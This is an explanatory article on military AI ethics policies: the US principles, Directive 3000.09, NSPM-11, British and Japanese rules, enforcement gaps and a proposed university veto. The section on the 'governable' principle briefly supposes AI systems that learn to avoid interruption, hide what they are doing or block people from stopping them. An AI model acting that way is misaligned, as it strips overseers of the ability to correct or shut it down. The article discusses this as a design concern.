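# Ethics policies for military AI research and development: enforcement and effect

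## What the policies are and where they apply

An ethics policy for military artificial intelligence (AI) is a written set of limits or duties that a funder, an armed force or a company places on military AI work, beyond what the law requires. The best-known set is the five AI Ethical Principles adopted in February 2020 by the US Department of Defense (DOD, or the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War). The European Union attaches ethical conditions to its defence research funding, and some AI companies have written their own limits into their contracts with armed forces.

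### The work that the policies cover

Military AI research and development ranges from university mathematics to software that analysts use every day. By February 2026, DOD had counted 378 uses of AI across the department, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Much of this work has little to do with firing weapons. The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, drafted the American principles. In the supporting document to its *AI Principles* (2019), the board expected most systems that combine AI with some autonomy to handle jobs such as maintenance, supply, battlefield medicine and disaster relief.

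Target recognition is the oldest of the three most disputed uses. Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. It also points analysts to unusual activity in near real time, and people decide how to act on what it finds.

Decision-support software goes a step further by recommending a route, a priority or a target. Stanley-Lockman (2021) compares the views of American allies in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, and treats command systems and intelligence software as an ethical problem that is separate from weapons and gets less attention. Part of the difficulty is technical. The Defense Innovation Board pointed out that a program that predicts what an enemy unit will do next may have no known right answer to test its output against.

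The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". This definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reported when it first appeared in November 2012, includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. Autonomy is distinct from AI, since some autonomous systems contain no AI and most AI is not used in weapons.

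These uses are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. Recognition software can supply information to a decision tool, which can in turn direct a weapon, and a rule written for the weapon may not cover the software or the tool. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) would count the whole software chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing terms.

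A project usually begins with a research grant. A ministry or public fund pays a laboratory to find out whether, for example, a neural network can tell a tank from a lorry in bad light. If it can, a military customer writes requirements and pays a contractor for a prototype. Testers compare the prototype with those requirements, officials decide whether to buy it, and the armed force trains people and fields the system.

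AI development can depart from this path in two places. Engineers can update a model already in the field with new data, which in effect creates a new, untested model. A commercial model may also enter near the end without any military grant behind it, so conditions on military research funding never apply to it.

### Three places to attach a policy

Ethics policies first apply at the grant stage. The European Defence Fund, the European Union's fund for joint defence research and development, screens proposals for ethical problems before it pays. It will not finance lethal autonomous weapons that leave people no meaningful control over strikes on human beings. Such conditions apply before any system exists, but only to those who seek the funding.

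Officials can also make approval a step in development, as the US Department of Defense does in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. All US weapons need testing and management approval, but certain autonomous weapons also need a review by senior officials. The directive requires these officials to approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. If engineers later change the algorithms or intended targets so much that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved, it needs both approvals again.

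The third place is the supplier's contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had safeguards against using its AI for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for contract changes that would remove them, and the company refused. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented.

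Contract terms can loosen limits on military AI as well as impose them. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Such a clause lets the military use the supplier's AI for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's own policy prohibits it.

### Law, treaties and enforcement

The law of armed conflict, or law of war, exists whether or not anyone writes an ethics policy. It consists of treaties, such as the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and customary rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. It forbids weapons, with or without AI, that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. The main text of the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019) places the ethics principles within this legal framework. The board also wrote that it did not design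 the principles to restrict the Defense Department's capabilities, which is relevant to judging their effect.

An ethics policy can be more detailed than the law of war and cover more uses of AI. It can require engineers to record where training data came from, which no Geneva Convention does. It can also cover software that helps choose which officers to promote, which the law of war does not address.

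States negotiate treaties with one another, so a defence minister cannot rewrite one alone. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons since 2013. Unlike a treaty, an ethics policy usually lasts only as long as whoever issued it wants to keep it. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) cancelled and replaced an earlier presidential memorandum and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.

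Whether a policy binds anyone in the meantime depends on enforcement, which has four elements:

- a clear duty;
- someone who checks whether people meet it;
- a penalty for breach;
- someone entitled to trigger that penalty.

The duties, checks and penalties in an ethics policy lose most of their effect if any one is missing. When nobody checks whether a duty is met, compliance depends on good will, and a penalty will not be applied if nobody has standing to invoke it.

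NSPM-11 is a fairly complete example, with all four elements, though the duty in it falls on suppliers. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads judge each company's conduct and are to end its contracts, as far as the law allows, if it repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies. They may grant waivers of up to a year, and must report each one to the president's advisers within 30 days. Because the same officials check and punish, an outsider might doubt their neutrality.

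The board's own 2019 proposal for the ethics principles recommended that the Pentagon's AI centre assess whether the department was implementing them properly. The recommendation includes no penalty and gives no one responsibility for initiating one.

### The five AI Ethical Principles

The board worked for 15 months, consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comment. DOD then adopted the board's five headings but changed the text under them. The final principles, published in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), apply to both combat and office software.

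Under the *Responsible* principle, DOD staff must use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. The board's draft also made people responsible for "outcomes", but the adopted version omits that word. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. American diplomats told a United Nations meeting in 2016 that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon.

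*Equitable* means taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The board avoided the word "fair" because the Pentagon does not want its fights to be evenly matched. It also wanted some bias, such as a targeting system's bias towards targeting combatants rather than civilians.

*Traceable* means that the relevant staff understand how a system works and how engineers built it, and that an auditor could follow the methods, data sources and design documents. The board suggested data sheets that record who collected a dataset and how, and logs of who used a system and for what purpose.

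*Reliable* means that each system has an explicit, well-defined use and is tested for safety, security and effectiveness within that use throughout its life. The board admitted that traditional tests are not enough for software that keeps learning after release.

*Governable* means that the department must build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and must keep "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such a system.

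### What "governable" requires

The argument about loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, depends on this fifth principle. The principle's wording is narrower than the idea of an off switch suggests.

The sentence requires the department to design systems that can be stopped, but it does not oblige any commander to stop one. It also does not specify who or what does the stopping. The board's draft referred to "human or automated" disengagement, but the adopted text drops those words. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that Shanahan attributed most of the differences between the two versions to lawyers. An automatic cut-out seems to satisfy either version. Elsewhere in its report, the board pointed to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when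 prices cross a set threshold.

The principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, so either is enough. In ordinary usage, disengaging a system means making it break off what it is doing, while deactivating it means turning it off. According to a footnote in the supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board considered whether people should be able to disable every AI system completely. It decided against asking for that because the Pentagon might already use weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point (such as a shell in flight), and a higher bar for AI could constrain the department. In the same footnote, the board called worries about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands" not unreasonable, and the principle is a compromise between those worries and the concern about constraining the department.

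The ability to stop a system that shows unintended behaviour also depends on a person or a monitoring program recognising that behaviour first. The board accepted that people cannot watch every decision, given the scale, speed and cost. It proposed engineering measures: cataloguing the ways a system might fail, isolating its parts from one another, and having it halt or consult a human when it operates outside its intended use.

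The board called safe interruption of systems that keep learning "no easy task". A program that learns from rewards can also learn from being stopped, and may then perform worse or avoid being interrupted. However, the board cited research in which learning programs arrived at the best behaviour despite interruptions by their operators.

Later American texts express the same idea in different words. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) summarises Directive 3000.09 as requiring that weapons "allow for termination". NSPM-11 uses the term "controllability", meaning the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That action could be a software patch rather than a shutdown. The memorandum also bars suppliers from being able to disable a system the forces depend on, so the government must control any off switch.

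All these versions depend on the off switch working when someone uses it. If an AI system could hide what it was doing or block people from stopping it, its designers would already have failed in their duty, and the principle includes no further steps for dealing with that failure.

### From 2012 to late 2026

- November 2012: DOD issues Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems.
- February 2020: DOD adopts the five AI Ethical Principles.
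- May 2021 to 2022: a memorandum sets six Responsible AI tenets, the priorities for carrying out the principles; a plan known as the Pathway follows, with 64 lines of effort.
- January 2023: DOD revises Directive 3000.09.
- January 2026: the Pentagon's new AI strategy puts speed first and orders "any lawful use" clauses.
- February and March 2026: Anthropic refuses to drop its safeguards, and the Pentagon acts against the company.
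- June 2026: NSPM-11 orders an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year.
- December 2026: a Pentagon memorandum sets deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command, two months after the defence secretary proposed it, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The Pentagon still uses the term "responsible AI", but its meaning has changed. It originally meant putting the five principles into practice. Under the January 2026 strategy, as GAO describes it, the term includes using models free of any supplier policy that might limit lawful military applications.

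Three questions remain about all such policies: whether anyone enforces them, what they change in the work of laboratories, companies and armed forces, and whether they would still matter if humans lost control of AI systems.

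## What the rules say and what would make them enforceable

Everyone who works under the US defence secretary has to follow his memoranda while they stand, but the next secretary can cancel a memorandum by issuing another. Statutes and regulations are harder to change, because only Congress can change a statute and an agency that wants to change a regulation normally has to publish a draft and take comments. The main American texts on the ethics of military AI are all memoranda, or plans that officials wrote under them. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons has much the same standing, and Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, describes it as internal policy rather than statute.

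### The American texts from 2020 to 2022

The US Department of Defense adopted five AI Ethical Principles on 21 February 2020 and announced them three days later. Each principle is a promise about what the department or its staff "will" do. In the announcement, the department made its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the "focal point" for coordinating their implementation, but did not give the centre power to reject a system.

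Officials told reporters that day that DOD would not field anything that failed to meet the principles. But according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles*, Lieutenant General Shanahan, the centre's head, wanted only to use "non-obligatory language in contracts" to ask suppliers how they intended to follow the principles. "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it," he said. DOD could keep its promise only if someone inside the department tested every system against the principles before fielding it, and in February 2020 the guidance for doing that did not yet exist.

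In May 2021, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021) reaffirmed the principles and set six tenets for implementing them: governance, the trust of the troops who use the systems, the product lifecycle, requirements, cooperation with allies and industry, and the workforce. The memorandum's firmest duties are administrative. Some 17 offices, including those of the inspector general and the general counsel, had 14 days to name a representative to a working council. Recommendations on buying AI were due after 120 days and a final plan after 150. The director of the AI centre was to "develop, assess, and report on" progress. The memorandum sets no consequences for missing a deadline or for a programme that ignores a principle. The plan was due in October 2021, and the department issued it in June 2022.

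The tenet on requirements is the one that could have given the principles some force. A council of senior officers approves a list of what the armed forces need from a new system, and testers later measure the system against it. If the list required that an operator be able to shut down a drone's targeting software within two seconds, testers would have a measurable standard for "governable", and a contractor that missed it might have to fix the product before being paid. But the tenet calls for responsible AI in "all applicable AI requirements", which leaves officials to decide which ones apply.

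The 2022 plan, the Pathway, turns the tenets into 64 lines of effort and names an office to lead each one. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) quotes the view of the Pathway's drafters that a "simple 'ethical review' prior to acquisition", or a last check before fielding, would not be enough. There is a good technical reason for this, since software changes after approval. However, a single review also gives an official the chance to block a system. When the work is spread across 64 lines, every office can finish its own part, such as a training course or a set of guidelines, without anyone being responsible for rejecting a particular system.

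### The January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed the Department of War's AI strategy (2026) on 9 January 2026. Its new definition of responsible AI rules out both supplier policies that limit lawful military uses and models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Hegseth gave the undersecretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put an "any lawful use" clause into contracts.

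The strategy omits the five principles without cancelling them. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) warned that commanders might now interpret the older policies in different ways or ignore them. Two less noticed provisions probably matter more. Hegseth told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". The principles, the tenets, the Pathway and Directive 3000.09 are all non-statutory, so on a plain reading the board could waive any of them. The strategy gives a general reason for doing so: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

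The same six-page document shows that a memorandum can contain enforceable rules. An office that refuses to hand over data must justify the refusal to an undersecretary within seven days, and the undersecretary can overrule it or take the matter to the deputy secretary. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Project leaders must demonstrate progress every month. Each of these rules has a clear duty, someone who checks compliance and an official who can act on a failure. The legal status of a memorandum did not prevent earlier officials from writing the ethics principles in the same way.

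*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy issued templates that purchasing staff can adapt to "document, solicit, and enforce" a set of AI principles. These are the administration's own principles on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in language models. Compliance with the underlying White House directives is mandatory, and bidders must supply documents showing that they meet them. Shanahan did not seek this kind of contract language for the ethics principles in 2020.

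The department had not released the wording of the "any lawful use" clause when a law firm's note on LexBlog described the plan. The civilian side of government has been more open and has softened its language. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, drafted *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* that would have licensed AI systems to the government "for any lawful Government purpose". The June 2026 redraft softened that licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final rules included changes that industry groups had requested, and were due to start on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

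Congress has set one requirement that the waiver board cannot waive. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the department to set up a team to assess AI models. According to Courtney's summary of section 1533, the team's framework must include "principles for the ethical use of AI". The department can still decide what those principles are.

### The British and Japanese texts

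The British equivalent, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is firmer in form. It is a Joint Service Publication, a type of internal rulebook. By the ministry's convention, the first part contains direction that staff must follow, and the second part contains guidance.

Each major organisation in the ministry has also appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. This is an improvement on a "focal point" because a named person is responsible. But each officer works for the organisation they oversee, and the public account of progress, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), is the officers' own report.

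An outside ethics panel advises the ministry but does not rule on projects. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that officials asked the panel for advice on how the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were putting the directive into practice, and did not want comments on its text at that point. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes the directive as applying mainly to government in its entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, so a private supplier would come under it chiefly through the terms of a contract.

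Japan's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) covers only the research and development of AI-equipped defence systems. The defence minister announced it in June 2025, and in the *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025) he linked the ministry's use of AI to new ways of fighting and a rapidly declining population. Officials first classify the equipment, then review it on legal and policy grounds, and then on technical grounds. A review at this stage comes earlier than most, but some of the work was already under way. The ministry's list of relevant projects in *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025) includes research on AI for drones that began in fiscal 2022.

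The force of the Japanese Ministry of Defense's guideline depends on whether a failed review ends a project, and the guideline's stated purposes leave this unclear. The ministry wants research to comply with international and domestic law and to keep appropriate human involvement, but it also wants to give companies predictable rules so that they will put more AI into defence equipment. Because the ministry runs both the guideline and the research programme, rejecting a project would mean stopping its own work.

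### An ethics rule with penalties

DOD already has one research ethics rule under which work can be stopped and money withheld. It protects human subjects, the people researchers study, and it covers AI research that involves them, such as pilots testing a new targeting display. Its two main parts are Part 219 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which is DOD's copy of a regulation that many federal agencies share, and DOD Instruction 3216.02, which adds the department's own procedures.

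The regulation grew out of a scandal. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service studied Black men with syphilis at Tuskegee without telling them their diagnosis, and it left them untreated even after penicillin became available. Under the rules that followed, research on people goes through several stages:

- The institution promises in writing to follow the rules and relies on a review board with at least five members, one of them from outside the institution.
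- The board must approve a study before it starts. Officials above the board can block a study that it has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has refused.
- For research that DOD funds at an outside institution, a DOD official must also review the approval before work with subjects begins.
- The board reviews riskier studies as they go on and can suspend them. DOD can inspect the records.
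- If an institution seriously fails to comply, DOD can suspend or end the funding and count the failure against later applications. The standard contract clause also provides for a stop-work order and a halt to payments.

The second stage differs most from the AI texts. A university president cannot overrule the review board, whereas a programme manager who wants to move faster can ask the Barrier Removal Board to set aside an ethics policy. The head of DOD can waive parts of the regulation for particular research, but normally only with advance notice and publication.

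The rule is also much narrower than the AI principles. Under the regulation, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board can therefore protect the pilot who tests the targeting display, but not the people it will later help to target. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, note this gap and add that boards vary in quality and that an institution's culture can undermine a board's independence.

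The table compares all the texts on the four elements of enforcement.

| Text | Duty | Who checks | Penalty | Who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ethical Principles (2020) | Broad, with words such as "appropriate" | AI centre coordinates | None | Nobody |
| Tenets memorandum (2021) | Firm on plans and deadlines, broad on systems | AI centre and working council | None | Nobody |
| Pathway (2022) | 64 lines of effort | Lead offices and the AI office | None | Nobody |
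| AI strategy (January 2026) | Firm, but about speed, data and contract terms | Senior officials, often monthly | Overruling by superiors, budget review | Undersecretaries and deputy secretary |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Binding on ministry staff | A senior officer in each organisation | Presumably ordinary staff or service discipline | Chain of command |
| Japanese guideline (2025) | Classification, then legal, policy and technical review | The ministry | Unclear whether a failed review ends a project | The ministry |
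| Human-subjects rules | Approval before research begins | Review board and DOD | Suspension of the study, payments or funding | Review board and DOD |

### Who can complain or sue

An alarm would most plausibly come from an insider. Anyone in the department can go to the inspector general, who investigates misconduct. Employees of defence contractors have legal protection against reprisals if they report a breach of a law, rule or regulation connected with a contract, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. An engineer who reports only that a system is not "traceable" may fall outside that protection, because it is not obvious that the traceability principle is a law, rule or regulation, or that breaching it creates such a danger.

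Outsiders face harder obstacles. To sue in a US federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A moral objection to a research programme is not such an injury. Someone hurt by a weapon has one, but the government has not consented to damages suits over combat in wartime, and judges are reluctant to review military decisions. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear a claim from the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory destroyed by American missiles in 1998, because it considered the decision to strike a matter for the elected branches.

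An injured person would also need to show that the agency owed them a legal duty. Courts generally treat an internal policy as a matter between an agency and its staff, unless the agency meant to bind itself towards the public. In practice, people also cannot complain that a classified system was never tested if they do not know it exists. The human-subjects rules offer only slightly more protection. Participants are told whom to contact about their rights, but courts have mostly found that the regulation itself gives them no right to sue.

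Businesses can bring challenges more easily because they have money at stake. A losing bidder can protest if officials ignore the terms on which they invited bids. Under the False Claims Act, an employee can sue on the government's behalf when a contractor lies about meeting an important contract term, and the contractor may have to pay three times the damage. Neither route can be used to enforce an ethics principle written in "non-obligatory language," but both could be if DOD made the principle an obligatory term of its contracts.

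A supplier can also go to court to defend itself. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) recounts how a district court blocked Pentagon measures against Anthropic in March 2026, while Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* covers an appeals ruling for the Pentagon. But these cases concern the government's treatment of a supplier, and neither gave an outsider a way to enforce DOD's own ethics principles.

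Congress is the remaining possible enforcer. It can hold hearings, order audits, withhold money and turn a policy into law. Members use these powerful tools on whole programmes or departments, but seldom on a single laboratory that skipped a review.

### When it pays to comply

A simple calculation shows how the elements of enforcement work together. It comes from the economics of crime, a field that Gary Becker founded in 1968. Suppose that a developer cares only about money. It will follow an ethics rule if

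p × s ≥ c

where p is the chance of being caught and punished for a breach, s is the size of the penalty, and c is the cost of complying. The left side is the loss that the developer should expect, on average, from breaking the rule.

In an invented example, a company is building target-recognition software under a rule that calls for an independent ethics review. The review costs $0.5 million and delays the work, which cuts the company's chance of winning a follow-on contract by 5 percentage points. If the contract is worth $50 million to the company, the delay costs it 5% of that, or $2.5 million, on average. The full cost of complying is therefore $3 million.

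Now suppose the company loses a $10 million grant if it is punished for skipping the review. It will comply only if p × 10 is at least 3, so the chance of punishment has to be at least 0.3. If officials punish one breach in ten, the penalty would have to be $30 million to have the same effect. In the first three rows of the table there is no penalty (s = 0), so p × s is zero however often inspectors visit, and more monitoring by the AI centre would not have changed whether a company of this kind complied.

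In this example, the delay accounts for $2.5 million of the $3 million cost of complying, and the review itself for the other $0.5 million. If the customer promised not to hold the delay against the company, complying would cost only $0.5 million, and a 5% chance of punishment would be enough. The January 2026 strategy has the opposite effect, because each week of review hurts a developer more when officials rank projects partly by speed.

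The chance of punishment, p, also has two parts: the chance that somebody finds the breach and the chance that somebody then acts on it. If inspectors find 60% of breaches and their superiors act on half of those, p is 0.3. If a waiver board excuses most of the cases that inspectors find, p falls towards zero even though the inspection record still looks excellent. The human-subjects rules avoid part of this problem by requiring a board's approval before research starts. Nobody has to discover the harm afterwards, although someone still has to notice if a researcher starts without approval. The possible loss under these rules is also large. On the same invented figures, a university that stands to lose $100 million in research funding would comply even if the chance of punishment were only 3%.

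The model leaves out several influences on real developers, including conscience, career and reputation. An engineer may insist on a review because she thinks it is right, even if nobody would find out it had been skipped. A programme manager who skips a review may have moved on before any penalty arrives, leaving his successor's budget to pay for it. If customers, recruits or investors hear about a breach, the damage to the developer's reputation can act as a penalty without any official imposing it, but this has little effect in secret programmes.

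The fourth is command. Soldiers who disobey a lawful order commit an offence, so an order can secure compliance at low cost and with few inspections. This works best when the order is specific. A court-martial could decide whether an officer fielded a system without a required signature much more easily than whether he used "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Command can also work against the policy, because the same officer may have orders to field the system by a set date.

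### The proposal for a veto

Sahoo and colleagues want to give research institutions a power over the military use of AI similar to the review board's. This "institutional veto power" would be a formal authority to halt the transfer or deployment of research when there is a credible risk of weaponisation or similar abuse. The veto would apply to later uses and leave researchers free to investigate and publish. Its triggers would be set in advance and include autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance of political opponents or ethnic minorities, and breaches of the laws of war.

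Under their model charter for a university, a committee of eight would consist of three researchers, two specialists in ethics or policy, two representatives of affected communities and a lawyer. Any committee member, faculty member or outside community representative could start a case. The committee would have 30 days to decide and would publish its reasons. A veto would need five votes. Researchers could appeal to a separate board, and the committee would review each veto every year. Law and university rules would protect committee members from retaliation.

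The first three texts in the table give nobody the power to trigger a penalty. The veto proposal names someone who can act and, unusually, gives people outside the military and the laboratory a right to start proceedings. To put it into effect, Sahoo and colleagues suggest that universities add use restrictions and audit rights to their licences, that funders make grants conditional on a veto committee, and that online repositories withdraw models from users who break the terms. Conferences and professional bodies would add softer pressure.

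The paper supports the case with a small mathematical model. In a chain of six organisations, responsibility is split equally, and each organisation after the first has a 95% chance of coordinating with the others. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or about 13%. A second equation describes competitors who gain by showing less restraint than their rivals. With the paper's default numbers, they settle at a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies the 13% by 0.15, so even perfect ethics paperwork prevents only about 2% of the harm.

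The account of the problem is plausible, but the model does not test whether a veto would solve it. Sahoo and colleagues assume that a veto makes enforceability 100% and sets restraint to whatever level the veto demands. Both assumptions would fail if the committee never used its veto or a licensee ignored it.

The paper cites ethics boards, nuclear inspections and export controls as precedents. Export control violations carry fines of up to $300,000 each for companies and prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals. All three precedents constrain powerful institutions to some degree, but they rest on a treaty or on government rules with legal force. Sahoo and colleagues say that their proposal needs no new treaty or government authority, but a university's licence terms are a much weaker basis for enforcement than a criminal statute.

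They list three main objections to their own proposal. The first is that a government could capture the veto and use it to suppress research that embarrasses it. They accept that the danger is real and answer it with narrow triggers, mixed committees, publicity, appeals and expiry dates. They also argue that the alternative is "no governance at all". This is an overstatement, because the law of war and existing weapons reviews would still apply.

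Another objection is that vetoes will slow research. Sahoo and colleagues reply that a review would take 30 to 60 days in projects that last for years, and that a rule applied to everyone puts nobody at a disadvantage. But if the rule covers only some universities, the result is the one in the invented company example above, where the careful laboratory loses its follow-on contract to a less careful one because of the delay.

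The last is about legitimacy, since nobody elected the committee. The proposed answer is to have communities or researchers choose the members, for fixed terms, and to hold meetings in public. Public meetings may be hard to combine with military research, much of which is secret. It is also unclear who would choose the representatives of a population in a war zone on another continent.

The design has some problems. Sahoo and colleagues say that the veto should not touch publication, but their sample grant condition requires the committee to review research before publication. If they drop that condition, anyone can use the published method, including the armed forces that the licence excludes. They want funders to enforce the system and name DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as one that could. DARPA would then be paying for a committee that could block the purpose of its grants. They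 also concede that an institution could set up a committee that complies on paper but never stops anything.

The proposal fits universities best, because they depend on grants and already know how to run a review board. It would have much less influence over a company that pays for its own model training and sells the models to the Pentagon under an "any lawful use" clause.

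## The review of autonomous weapons before development

Of all the American ethics policies for military AI, Directive 3000.09 comes closest to being able to stop a weapon's development. It already gives senior Pentagon officials a power similar to the veto that Sahoo and colleagues propose for universities, since they can refuse either of the two approvals that certain autonomous weapons need. The version in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), includes a flow chart with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system" for weapons that fail the review.

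### Which weapons need approval

Suppose an Army laboratory is working on a small armed drone. A soldier sends it to an area of 10 by 10 kilometres, where it circles for up to 40 minutes looking for vehicles that carry air-defence radar. When it finds one, it dives and explodes. Whether this drone needs senior review depends mainly on whether a person or the drone picks the vehicle.

If an operator watches a drone's video and picks the vehicle to attack, the weapon is "semi-autonomous" and exempt from the review. It remains exempt even if software finds and ranks the vehicles and steers the final dive, as long as the operator selects the target. The operator can also select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank does not count as a group. An operator who orders the drone to attack three vehicles that a scout has just reported is using a semi-autonomous weapon.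 If he orders it to attack any vehicle of the same model in the area, the weapon is autonomous, because the software decides which ones to destroy.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt too:

- weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises (the Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, is an example);
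- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

These exemptions apply only when the target is equipment, so a weapon whose software selects people always needs review. The Army's drone attacks equipment, but it seeks out its targets, so it fits none of the exemptions. Having a soldier watch the video and call off bad dives would not exempt it, because supervision exempts only defensive weapons.

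The directive does not apply to unarmed systems, mines or cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. The directive also does not cover software that only recommends targets, unless that software is part of a weapon.

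If the Army decided that its drone was exempt, it would have to record that decision in writing before development and again before fielding. It could ask a Pentagon working group for advice, but the directive does not require anyone outside the Army to confirm the decision. If an Army official wrongly classed the drone as semi-autonomous, the senior officials might never find out.

### The two approvals

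In a large programme, formal development begins only at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. In smaller programmes, it begins only after engineers have matured the technology and reviewed a preliminary design. The Army's laboratory could therefore invent the drone, build early prototypes and fly them without any senior official's approval. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as "fielding" either.

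When the Army is ready for formal development, it sends a request to the office of the undersecretary for policy. Three officials must approve the request: the undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, when the undersecretary for acquisition replaces the undersecretary for research and engineering. Staff from the Pentagon's legal, testing and AI offices, among others, support these officials through the working group, which has no members from outside the government.

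The officials have to verify different things each time.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations show that the equipment, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on an attack | The drone will keep to the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask the operator | No separate item |
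| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using it take account of this risk | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safety and security measures are in place, with monitoring for changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Realistic tests have taken place, and engineers can reprogram the system quickly to correct unintended behaviour |
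| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| AI Ethical Principles | Plans exist to ensure consistency with them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At the first review, the officials might ask what the drone does if it has found no radar after 40 minutes, or if an ambulance is parked beside the one it finds. At the second review, they should see test results. The directive requires the Army to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and gives no figure for an acceptable level. If the drone mistakes a lorry for a radar vehicle in one attack out of 50, launching 100 drones would destroy two lorries on average. The officials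 could approve or refuse such a weapon and comply with the directive either way.

Suppose officials approve an autonomous drone for use against radar vehicles in open desert, and the Army later wants it to hunt supply lorries in towns. The Army needs both approvals again because the targets and surroundings are new. An update that only helps the drone recognise the same radars in rain probably needs neither. Many updates will fall between these cases, and the test is whether the changed weapon "substantially" differs from the approved one. This is harder to police because the directive also requires fast reprogramming, which lets engineers correct mistakes but could also change what the drone attacks overnight.

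### Human judgment and human control

Both approvals depend on whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, on what this phrase means. In her reading, people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't need to control it by hand. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

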